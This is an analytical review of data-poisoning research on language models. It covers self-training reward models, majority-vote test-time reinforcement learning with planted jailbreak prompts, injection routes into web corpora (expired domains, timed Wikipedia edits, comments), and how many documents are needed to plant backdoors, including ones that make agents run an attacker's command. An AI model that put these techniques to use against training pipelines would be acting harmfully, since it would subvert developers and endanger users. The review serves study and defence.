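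Softer labels may work better. SSRM treats an accepted pseudo-label as certain, so a planted pair keeps increasing $w$. If the target were 0.95 instead of 1, $w$ would stop rising at 0.94, where the predicted probability reaches 0.95. With a target of 0.9, the value GRAM uses for its annotated pairs, $w$ would stop at 0.20. Both limits are below the 1.39 at which equal-quality pairs begin to pass. The limits depend on the toy model's fixed weight on quality, but softer labels should also limit $w$ more widely, because a model that isn't trained towards certainty gains less from an extra clue.

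### Reasons to expect the attack to carry over

SSRM has the two properties that the image attacks exploit. It trains on its own confident predictions, and it starts with few annotations, one for every fifteen unlabeled pairs in the Llama experiment. The attacker may also know the reward model's starting weights. Knowing the starting weights made Carlini's attack faster, but it would help less here, because Llama scored only 51.99 on RewardBench before training on any annotations, which is close to guessing. The attacker would also need a good imitation of the annotated pairs, which would have been easy to make for SSRM because those pairs came from public datasets.

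Text may be easier to poison than images in one respect. Small triggers failed against FixMatch because random cropping often removed them. SSRM's only comparable step shuffles the order of the two responses but leaves their text intact, so even a short marker would remain at every pass.

Writing suitable text does not seem to be a serious obstacle either. In *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2021) built correctly labeled poison for text classifiers. Words can't be adjusted by tiny amounts as pixels can, so they searched for sentences with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the most promising candidates. Their attack shows that clean-label poisoning of text is possible, but it doesn't test the self-labeling step, because it targeted supervised classifiers, where the poison arrives with its label attached.

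Reward models also pick up markers without any attacker, and length is the best-known example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a language model told to favour longer answers would reproduce 57.1% of the human choices in Chatbot Arena. Used alone, a feature that predictive would justify a $w$ of about 0.29. Trained models seem to rely on such markers more than the human data justify. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a set of such surface features had an average correlation of +0.36 with trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's.

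If an attacker chose length as the marker, $w$ would start above zero, but the clean data would contain thousands of counterexamples that push it down, because the two responses in nearly every pair differ in length. With a rare marker, $w$ starts at zero, but almost nothing in the clean data pushes it down.

In SSRM's own results, self-training may have amplified a preference for length. He et al. attribute a fall in Gemma's accuracy on the harder chat comparisons to a conflict of biases, because the ordinary chat comparisons favour longer answers and the harder ones favour simpler ones. PairRM's accuracy on the harder comparisons also fell during self-training. If the explanation is the same, self-training strengthened a bias that PairRM already had. But the Llama model's accuracy on those comparisons rose from 40.79 to 59.21. The direction of the change seems to depend on the model, as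 we would expect from the theorem's conditions.

### Reasons to doubt it

The chain attack looks unlikely to work on SSRM. An attacker can't average two sentences like two photographs, although a language model could perhaps write a series of gradually changing responses, much as Carlini's image generator drew intermediate pictures. A bigger problem is that SSRM labels its pool three times, while the label took about 70 passes through the data to cross the chain in the FixMatch run that Carlini recorded. SSRM also lacks the training on altered copies that helps a label spread to neighbouring images.

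An image attacker can add the trigger to pictures of horses, but preference data has no class of winning responses to copy, because a response that wins one comparison may lose the next. The marker also has an effect only if one response has it and the other doesn't. Preferences have only two outcomes, so the attack is harder to measure, because a model that ignores the marker will still choose the marked response half the time. Having two outcomes also makes the attacker's task simpler in one way, because a comparison has only one wrong label, whereas Carlini's chains sometimes spread the label of a third class.

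The marker may also add little to what the model can already learn. For two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, Shejwalkar and colleagues' backdoor worked only about 65% of the time, even though the classifier recognised the class well. They suspect those classes were so easy to learn that the classifier could learn them without the trigger. Similarly, raising the weight on quality from 2 to 4 in the toy model would reduce the planted pair's pull on $w$ from 0.12 to 0.02. A reward model that judges quality well should therefore resist this poison better, though it would also label the planted pairs more reliably.

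Some features of PerSPL could protect it. Xu and colleagues give the annotated pairs 60% to 80% of the weight in the loss, excluding the centering penalty, regardless of the pool's size. In contrast, pseudo-labeled pairs made up 88% of SSRM's last training set. PerSPL also resets its scoring layer before each round and calibrates its scores only on annotated comparisons.

However, calibration probably wouldn't stop a marker. If no annotated response carries the marker, the calibration curve can't separate the marker's bonus from real quality, and it will turn an inflated score into a confident "good". A successful attack could also spread between users. PerSPL's scoring layer has two to five shared components, which each user combines in different proportions. For a new user, PerSPL keeps the components fixed and learns only the proportions, so the new user would inherit any component that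 rewards the marker.

### When the model writes its own responses

The attack is hardest to carry out if the developer's own model fills the pool. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, treat self-rewarding training as a form of self-training. A language model answers a set of unlabeled prompts, ranks its own answers, and trains on the rankings with DPO. An outsider can supply prompts but can't put a marker on the better answer. If a planted prompt leads the model to use the marker in every answer, the marker terms cancel and $w$ doesn't change. The attacker would need prompts that make the model use the marker in only some answers, and the model would have to rank those answers higher.

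Self-rewarding models can also go wrong without an attacker. Wang, He and colleagues note that the gains of models with about 7 billion parameters may shrink after several rounds, and they suspect that bias accumulates. The model has to pick a winner even when two answers are equally good, and then trains on the choice as if it were certain. Such near-ties drive the second stage of the toy example, and an accidental preference for some feature could grow in the same way if it decided enough of them.

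CREAM's remedy is to rank the answers again with the model from the previous round. The less the two rankings agree, the closer the training target moves to an even split. At first, this would probably slow the model in learning to prefer a marker, because the marker would not affect how the earlier model ranks near-ties. It would protect less once both models preferred the marker, because their rankings would then agree.

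### An experiment that would settle it

SSRM would be a good test bed, because the pool's true labels exist and the researchers only have to hide them. The marker can be harmless, such as a rare but natural closing phrase. It should be one that the policy already writes now and then, or reinforcement learning will have nothing to reward. The main comparison needs five conditions:

| Condition | What changes | What it tests |
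|---|---|---|
| Clean | No planted pairs | How the model treats the marker normally |
| Attack | Marker on the better response in 656 unlabeled pairs | Whether planted pairs create a preference for the marker |
| Random marker | Marker on a randomly chosen response in the same pairs | Whether the link with quality matters, or only the marker's presence |
| True labels | Same accepted pairs as in the attack, with their hidden labels restored | Whether the model's own labels add to the effect |
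| Counterexamples | The attack, plus 50 annotated pairs with the marker on the worse response | Whether a few honest labels can stop it |

The most important comparison is between the attack and the true labels. If both produce the same preference for the marker, the result is ordinary clean-label poisoning, and self-training did not contribute to it. If the attack produces a stronger preference that grows from round to round, self-training is amplifying the poison. Researchers should also repeat the attack with 66 and 6,560 planted pairs, with soft labels, and with a single round of self-training.

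The main measure should isolate the marker from quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* does something close to this by pairing a response with a version that has more of the feature being studied but otherwise the same content. A model that prefers the marked version with a probability of 0.82, averaged over both orders of presentation, has a $w$ of about 1.5. A second test would add the marker to worse responses and measure how large a quality gap it can overcome. The researchers should also log which planted pairs pass the threshold in each round, since a failed attack could mean either that the filter rejected the poison or that the model learned nothing from it. Testing on RewardBench would show whether the attack lowers ordinary accuracy.

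Finally, the experiment should train a policy on each reward model and count how often the policy writes the marker when the prompt doesn't ask for it. A separate version of the experiment for self-rewarding models would let the attacker plant only prompts.

The experiment would take a moderate amount of compute, about 7,000 GPU-hours of training for ten repetitions of all five conditions. Training the Llama model once on all 700,000 pairs took He and colleagues 128 GPU-hours. The four training runs in the full SSRM procedure cover about 780,000 pairs in total, so they would take roughly 140 GPU-hours, plus the time to label the pool. The smaller Gemma model would need only about a quarter of the compute, but testing it alone wouldn't show whether larger models resist the attack better. The Llama results on the harder chat comparisons are weak evidence that they might.

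## What happens when the reward is the model's own majority vote?

The planted pairs from the previous section remain untested, but researchers have tested planted prompts on a policy that labels its own training data. They used test-time reinforcement learning, in which the policy's majority vote replaces a separate reward model. An attacker can therefore only add prompts for which the policy's usual answers produce a bad vote.

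### How a vote becomes a reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the method. They sampled 64 responses to each question, extracted the final answer from each, and took the most frequent answer, $\hat{y}$, as the label. A response with the answer $y_i$ then earns

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_i = \hat{y} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They trained the model on 32 of the 64 responses and repeated the process with the updated model, so the labels could change as it learned. The training questions were the test questions, without their answers. On AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

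Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, give an example with eight responses, in which the correct answer comes second:

| Answer | Votes | Reward from the vote | Reward if the correct answer were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D (correct) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The vote gives the wrong reward to five of the eight responses, the three Bs and the two Ds. The other three are wrong and rightly earn nothing, even though the label is also wrong. Zuo and colleagues call a correct reward from a wrong label a "lucky hit", which helps explain why the method works on hard questions. At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its responses, so most of its mistakes didn't match the wrong label.

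To turn rewards into updates, Zuo and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response with the others to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. In the example, each B response gets +1.29 and every other response gets −0.77, so training makes the correct answer less likely. If a share $p$ of the responses agrees with the label, the total push towards the winning answer is

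$$p \cdot \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The push toward the majority answer is strongest, at 0.5, when half the responses agree, and it falls to zero when all of them do. A wrong answer with a moderate lead therefore gains quickly, and once every response gives that answer, there is no rival response left to reward. This fits the finding in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2026) that responses with medium agreement are the main source of wrong rewards and that comparing responses within a group can amplify the errors.

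*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training a model on its own majority vote drives the probability of its most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes errors caused by a small sample, which more votes reduce, from errors caused by the model preferring the wrong answer, which more votes don't reduce. For example, if a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one 40% of the time, the vote picks the wrong one 68% of the time with 5 responses, 79% with 15 and about 95% with 65.

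### Planted prompts in a maths dataset

Khattar and colleagues, in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when some of the questions are harmful requests. They used five Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, all already trained to follow instructions. The ordinary training data was AMC, a set of 83 competition problems. They added about 50 harmful prompts, equal to 60% of the size of AMC and roughly 38% of the mixed pool.

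The prompts came from three public collections of jailbreaks, which are requests written to get past a model's refusals. The prompts in one collection, Llama Artifacts, were tuned against the 8-billion-parameter Llama model used in the experiment. For each collection, the table shows the percentage of held-out prompts that drew a harmful response, as judged by a safety classifier, before and after training on other prompts from that collection.

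| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 27 → 5 | 41 → 3 | 74 → 0 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 22 → 10 | 36 → 2 | 82 → 94 |
| Llama-1B | 9 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 18 → 0 |
| Llama-3B | 5 → 1 | 35 → 16 | 8 → 0 |
| Llama-8B | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 88 |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that training strengthens whichever behaviour already dominates. The evidence is good for refusals, since harmful compliance fell or stayed at 1% in all twelve cases where it started below 50%. The evidence is much weaker for harmful behaviour, because only three cases started above 50%, and compliance rose in one, barely changed in another and fell from 74% to zero in the third.

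Their explanation for this asymmetry also accounts for the odd result. On prompts without a numerical answer, the vote-counting program treats the last token of each response as the answer. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, while harmful responses end in many different ways. If 48 of 64 responses comply but have many different endings, and the other 16 are refusals that end alike, the refusals win the vote. The winning behaviour is therefore the one that produces the largest block of matching answers, which need not be the one the model shows most often.

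The harmful prompts also reduced the models' gains in mathematics. In all fifteen cases, accuracy was 1.5 to 14 percentage points lower than after training on AMC alone. Both Qwen models still improved on their starting accuracy, but the Llama models finished below theirs in eight of nine cases, sometimes only slightly. Llama-3B rose from 22.0% to 31.5% with clean data but fell to 18.1% with JailbreakV-28k prompts in the pool. In the training logs, the researchers found models reusing stock phrases across unrelated problems, including a claim that the problem was a classic one with the answer 0.

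An attacker who wants a model to comply with more harmful requests might do better with harmless prompts than with jailbreaks. When Khattar and colleagues replaced the jailbreaks with 50 ordinary instructions from a public dataset, compliance with JailbreakV-28k prompts rose in all five models. It rose from 4% to 20% in Llama-3B and from 9% to 22% in Llama-1B, but only from 1% to 3% in Llama-8B. Training on AMC alone had left compliance flat or slightly lower. The researchers suggest that the models earned rewards for following instructions and then followed harmful ones too. Such prompts contain nothing harmful for a content filter to catch, and users could add them without any bad intent.

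### Why a simple filter failed

The researchers also designed an attack in which each prompt combined a harmful request with a maths question. The vote depended only on the numerical answer to the maths question. A response could therefore earn a full reward while complying with the harmful request, and training reinforced the whole response.

For Llama-3-8B, the harmful requests came from Llama Artifacts, and the model already obeyed them about 90% of the time. The attack carried over to JailbreakV-28k, a different collection of requests that the model had almost always refused. After training on the combined prompts, its harmful compliance on that collection rose from about 1% to 45%, and its maths accuracy fell to 3.3%.

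Khattar and colleagues then tried a filter that gives no reward when the winning answer isn't a number. It worked against plain jailbreaks on Qwen-0.5B, the only model for which they show this test. The harmful prompts no longer earned rewards, so the model didn't refuse more and kept its gains in maths. The filter did not stop the combined prompts on Qwen-0.5B or Qwen-1.5B, because their winning answers were numbers and the filter ignores the text before the final answer.

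The conditions in these experiments strongly favored the attacker. In the combined attack, every training prompt was malicious. Even in the mixed pool, 38% of the prompts were planted, compared with 1% when Chen, Guo and colleagues attacked a policy trained with a fixed reward model. By the published settings, training used each prompt about 21 times, whereas a system that learns from a live stream might use it once. Training also left out the penalty for drifting away from the original model that many developers include in reinforcement learning.

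The combined attack also depended on which harmful requests it used. When the researchers built the prompts for Llama-3-8B from JailbreakV-28k instead, compliance rose for the first 100 training steps and then returned to its usual level. In a smaller test that varied the share of planted prompts, a larger share sometimes produced more refusals, but not consistently. The results therefore give little basis for predicting what a 1% share would do, or how a much larger model would respond.

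A model can also learn from its users' prompts without voting. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots that update themselves on the text of each query. They found that learning from an attacker's queries raised compliance with harmful requests by an average of 13 percentage points across four models, though screening the queries flagged every attack.

### Wrong majorities without an attacker

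Majority-vote training can also go wrong on ordinary maths questions. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed individual problems through training with three models. On average, the model could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably. It lost accuracy on 21.6% that it could solve at first, and learned to solve only 0.7%.

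The losses were concentrated in the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B. It got worse on more than half of the problems in MATH-500, a standard set of 500 (the paper gives both 53.8% and 60.2%). On the problems it ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time at first, but almost never by the last third of training, and the model rarely recovered on such problems. Qwen3-4B, which could already solve most of the set, got worse on only 0.8%.

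Lin and colleagues argue that average accuracy hides this damage, but their figures for Llama are hard to reconcile. On the problems that got worse, the share of correct responses fell by 63 percentage points on average, and no sizeable group of problems improved. That should have lowered overall accuracy by at least 34 points, yet the paper reports a rise from 43.9% to 52.1%. The two measurements may use differently sampled responses. Early competition followed by lock-in is plausible given how the reward works, but the exact share of damaged problems is doubtful.

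With longer training, a model can stop answering the questions. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that correctly calculated that a solution contained 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a problem about a spinning wheel. Every response to each question ended in 0, so the vote was unanimous and every response earned the full reward.

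According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026), this kind of collapse appears only when a model trains on many problems together. Ding argues that because the problems share parameters, a small shift towards one answer on some problems also makes that answer more likely on others, where the vote then reinforces it. In a small network, removing the shared direction of change prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also finds that small datasets prevent collapse.

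Wrong labels do harm when their errors add up in a common direction, but isolated mistakes seem to matter much less. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) estimates that, at practical batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a prompt comes from that prompt's own contribution to the update, and the rest comes from the other prompts in the batch. Held-out problems with a wrong majority answer also switched to a correct one about three times as often as they would from resampling alone.

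If this is right, an attacker would struggle to teach a model a wrong answer to one question, because the rest of the batch would outweigh the planted prompt. Changing a general habit, such as refusing or complying, should be easier, since many different planted prompts can push the model in the same direction. This would explain why the combined prompts affected requests that were never in the training pool. However, Khattar and colleagues used batches of only eight prompts, so a single prompt probably had more influence than it would in a larger batch.

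### Repairs

Most proposed repairs adjust how the votes count. Lin and colleagues track how often the winning answer to a problem changes from one step to the next, which they can measure without knowing the correct answer. This "flip rate" rises early in training and drops as the model settles on an answer, before test accuracy diverges. Their method, TTRL-Guard, shrinks the rewards while the winner keeps changing and gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes. After a contested answer has settled, it skips many of the updates on that problem.

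On Llama-3.2-3B, TTRL-Guard reduced the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%, and average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 24.1% to 29.2%. According to the paper, it should work best when the model initially gets 30% to 70% of its answers right. TTRL-Guard would probably do little about a planted prompt that the model answers in the same harmful way from the start, because the winning answer would rarely change.

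*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proposes more cautious updates on prompts where the vote is close, which protects against labels that another sample of responses might have reversed. Across six benchmarks and five models, its method matched or beat the best competing one in 24 of 30 settings. But when a large majority of responses agree on a wrong answer, the label still looks reliable, and the paper concludes that such majorities generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

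Wang and colleagues weight each vote by the model's confidence in its reasoning, so in their example D can beat B with fewer votes. They also give different groups of responses their own labels, and the two changes together raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 58.2% to 62.2%. The weighting helps when the model is less confident in its mistakes than in its correct answers. But the confidence still comes from the model being trained, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that safeguards like this leave the reward tied to the model's own answers.

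*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds outside evidence to the vote. A second language model turns each response's reasoning into a short computer program and runs it. If the program's result matches the response's answer, that response counts as several votes. Five votes worked best for the paper's main model. In the eight-response example, confirming just one of the two D responses would give D six votes against three for B.

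The method beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. The checker judged only about 73% of responses correctly, which is probably why giving extra votes to responses that passed worked better than throwing out every response that failed. On logic puzzles, where a solver could check the answers, the difference was much larger. Plain voting lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while verification raised it to 78.5%.

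This repair needs a task that a program can check, and it might not stop the combined prompts. If a response complies with the harmful request and also solves the maths problem, the program will confirm the answer and give the response extra votes. A defence would also have to judge the rest of the response, which developers normally need a reward model to do.

Other language models could supply some of that judgement. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) replaced a model's own vote with the consensus of several other models and fine-tuned the model on the responses that matched. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 4.5 points of accuracy on a maths benchmark, compared with 1.5 points when it used its own vote. At 7 billion parameters, neither kind of vote had a clear advantage. The experiment did not include planted prompts. Outside voters should help most when they don't share the policy's weaknesses,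 so if a jailbreak works on all of them, the response it produces could still win the vote.

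## How does planted text get into web-scale training data, and how much is needed?

Text on the public web can reach a model long before anyone builds a reward model on that model or rewards it for agreeing with its own votes. Publishing a page is easy, but a planted page has no effect unless a training corpus includes it and the developer's filters keep it. Researchers have mostly studied how poisoned text gets into training data separately from how much of it is needed to affect a model.

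### Buying an address that a dataset lists

If a dataset is only a list of web addresses, an attacker can buy a listed domain and replace its content. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that this works because domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, while each user downloads a new copy of the files, perhaps years after the dataset's makers looked at them. The list is public, so the attacker doesn't have to guess which pages a developer will use.

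"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" checked ten datasets in 2022. Three contain photographs of faces labeled with names, and the other seven pair images with captions. Someone who bought an expired domain could replace the images hosted there but not their captions or names, which are stored in the dataset's list of links. The table shows how much of each dataset was on expired domains and how much an attacker could have bought for $1,000. The purchasable shares are lower bounds, and the last column is calculated from them.

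| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Purchasable for $1,000 | Images that would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
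| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 250,000 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 450,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |

Elsewhere the paper gives a slightly different range for $1,000, from 0.02% to 0.79%. Older datasets have lost more of their domains, so an attacker can control a larger share of the images in them. But the same money buys far more images in the newer datasets because they are so much bigger. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, about 41,000 or 75,000 images respectively. COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day of its release because some of its domains had lapsed during the nearly one year it took to collect.

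People were still downloading even the old datasets. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each one and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To test the effect, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-and-text model on it. The attack made the model give a chosen image the attacker's label 60% of the time, and it made a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

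This route probably matters less for text. Most of the text in open language-model corpora comes from Common Crawl, an archive that saves copies of the pages it visits. It supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open corpus, and all the documents in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. Someone who buys a domain after the crawl can't change the saved copy, though they could change what the next crawl saves.

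### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl its live site and instead publishes full copies of its articles twice a month. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time would seldom get into a copy. But the copying takes nearly a day and follows a documented order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about half an hour when most articles would be copied. An edit that is live at that moment stays in the copy permanently, even if an editor soon removes it from the site.

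The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in this way. The estimate accounts for edits made too late to be copied and edits that editors undo before the copy is made. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of those editions were easier to poison than English. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable. The researchers made no test edits, and they expect that rate limits and bans would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

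How much this matters for a language model depends on how much of its corpus is Wikipedia. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) put Wikipedia at 4.3% of the data behind the open OLMo models in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, so an attacker could have reached about 0.27% of the corpus through Wikipedia alone. In Dolma 3, the project's newer corpus, Wikipedia is only 0.067% of documents, and 6.5% of that is about 0.004% of documents. The two shares may use different units, so the drop is hard to measure exactly. Still, English Wikipedia has millions of articles, and even 0.1% of them would be several thousand documents.

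### Commenting on other people's pages

An attacker could plant text on many ordinary websites through their comment sections. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text planted this way would end up in a training corpus. Without posting anything on live sites, they replaced real comments in saved Common Crawl pages with test passages averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the text extraction and filtering used for Dolma 3. The table shows what happened to the pages at each step.

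| Step | Share of remaining pages that pass | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Planted text survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes rule-based filters, such as length and repetition | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The first figure comes from a sample of 181,857 pages. The final 0.13% (the paper's introduction says 0.15%) is small mainly because most pages have no comments. On pages with comments, the planted text survived about 4% of the time.

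The filters judge whole pages, so they mostly measure the quality of the page the comment is on. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time and pages with planted comments 5.5%, a difference Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. Removing duplicate documents made no difference either. Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but their content doesn't appear in the text that Common Crawl saves.

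Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In a separate test, rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims that one company was better than another. Fluent opinions therefore seem more likely than nonsense to survive rewriting, which is a concern because they could influence a model's preferences.

The study has two main weaknesses. It tested only one filtering pipeline, and large companies may use stricter ones. It also counted every page where it detected comments, although some sites would block automated posts. But it sampled pages at random, and an attacker who chose pages carefully would presumably do better.

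Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. They chose 250 because Souly and colleagues had found that this many was enough to plant a backdoor.

### Why a count differs from a percentage

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half or twice as much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions, and ran every combination three times.

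The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They used perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's writing by more than 50. The increase was above 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

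The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. As a share of the largest run, that is

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

or about one token in 620,000. For the 600-million-parameter model, trained on 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035%. If the attack had needed that percentage at every size, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents. At the 0.1% rate common in earlier research, it would have required about 155,000.

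A larger corpus protects the model if an attack requires a fixed percentage of planted text, because the attacker then has to write more. If a fixed amount is enough, a larger corpus offers no protection and may even help the attacker, because it draws on more sources that outsiders can write to.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. Another likely reason is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so they do little to counteract it, as with the marker in the toy reward model. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, so real models do forget a little.

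Souly and colleagues' threshold, which lies between 168,000 and 420,000 poisoned tokens, is roughly consistent with earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who planted gibberish backdoors in models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens. The attack clearly worked when 0.001% of the tokens, or a million, were poisoned, but not when 100,000 were. Because the models were all trained on the same amount of text, the experiments couldn't show whether the number or the percentage of poisoned tokens mattered.

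### More complex behaviour needs more poison

Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the 250-document result does not prove that so few documents could plant a complex behaviour in a leading model. Later experiments support this caution.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a backdoor that would make a model run the attacker's command when a trigger appeared in its input. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained them on clean data to carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They gave the model 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted a success if it produced the command at least once. This measure is generous, but a real agent might also encounter the trigger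 many times.

With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on 92.7% of prompts and in 50.9% of single attempts. The trigger was ordinary text the agent might come across in normal work. When the trigger was a rare string of characters instead, success fell to 10.5% of prompts. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests of ability.

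The next table shows how success with the rare-string trigger changed with the number of documents. Each entry is the percentage of prompts on which the trigger succeeded in a single training run, measured after all later training. A dash means there is no result for that combination.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
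|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| 2,500 | 0.1 | – | 1.4 |
| 50,000 | 0.6 | 20.8 | 0.8 |

With the ordinary-text trigger, 250 documents also failed at all three sizes. These documents were much shorter than the gibberish ones, at about 200 tokens each by the paper's figures. The run with 2,500 documents therefore contained about 500,000 poisoned tokens, close to the 420,000 that reliably planted gibberish, but the command appeared on only 1.4% of prompts.

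The bottom row doesn't support the idea that this behaviour requires a fixed number of poisoned documents. The same 50,000 documents had a strong effect on the middle model and almost none on the other two. The row doesn't support a fixed percentage either, since the smallest model had the highest poisoning rate and the weakest result. Single runs are noisy. Even at the 0.1% rate, three repetitions with the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the ordinary-text trigger ranged from 24% to 84%.

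The evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters, rather than their share of the data, is better in fine-tuning, the training that follows pretraining. *SilentCall* (2026) planted a hidden action in a 4-billion-parameter model over 161 fine-tuning runs. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 examples made up 49% of the data, but it often did with about 1,000 or more. Adding clean data did not protect the model. Souly and colleagues had also found that the number of poisoned examples was the main factor when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, using between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples.

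So the near-constant number seems to hold only for a given behaviour and a given kind of document. Nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough to teach a model anything subtler than producing gibberish. The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, so any claim about whether the result holds for today's leading models is a guess.

Comment sections also look less promising because comments are short. A 37.5-word comment is about 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain about 3% as much poisoned text as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. Graf and colleagues treat a comment and a document as equal in their calculation. An attacker might need many more comments, even for the gibberish attack.

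### Does the poison survive later training?

Developers never release a chatbot straight from pretraining. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a base model into an assistant, but Zhang and colleagues had done so at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. They trained their models on examples of good answers and then on preferences, using clean data for both. Three of four planted behaviours survived:

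| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Survived? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Yes, for up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating private text from the prompt | Yes | Yes, more strongly in larger models |
| Favouring one product or false fact over another | No | Yes |
| Obeying harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect |

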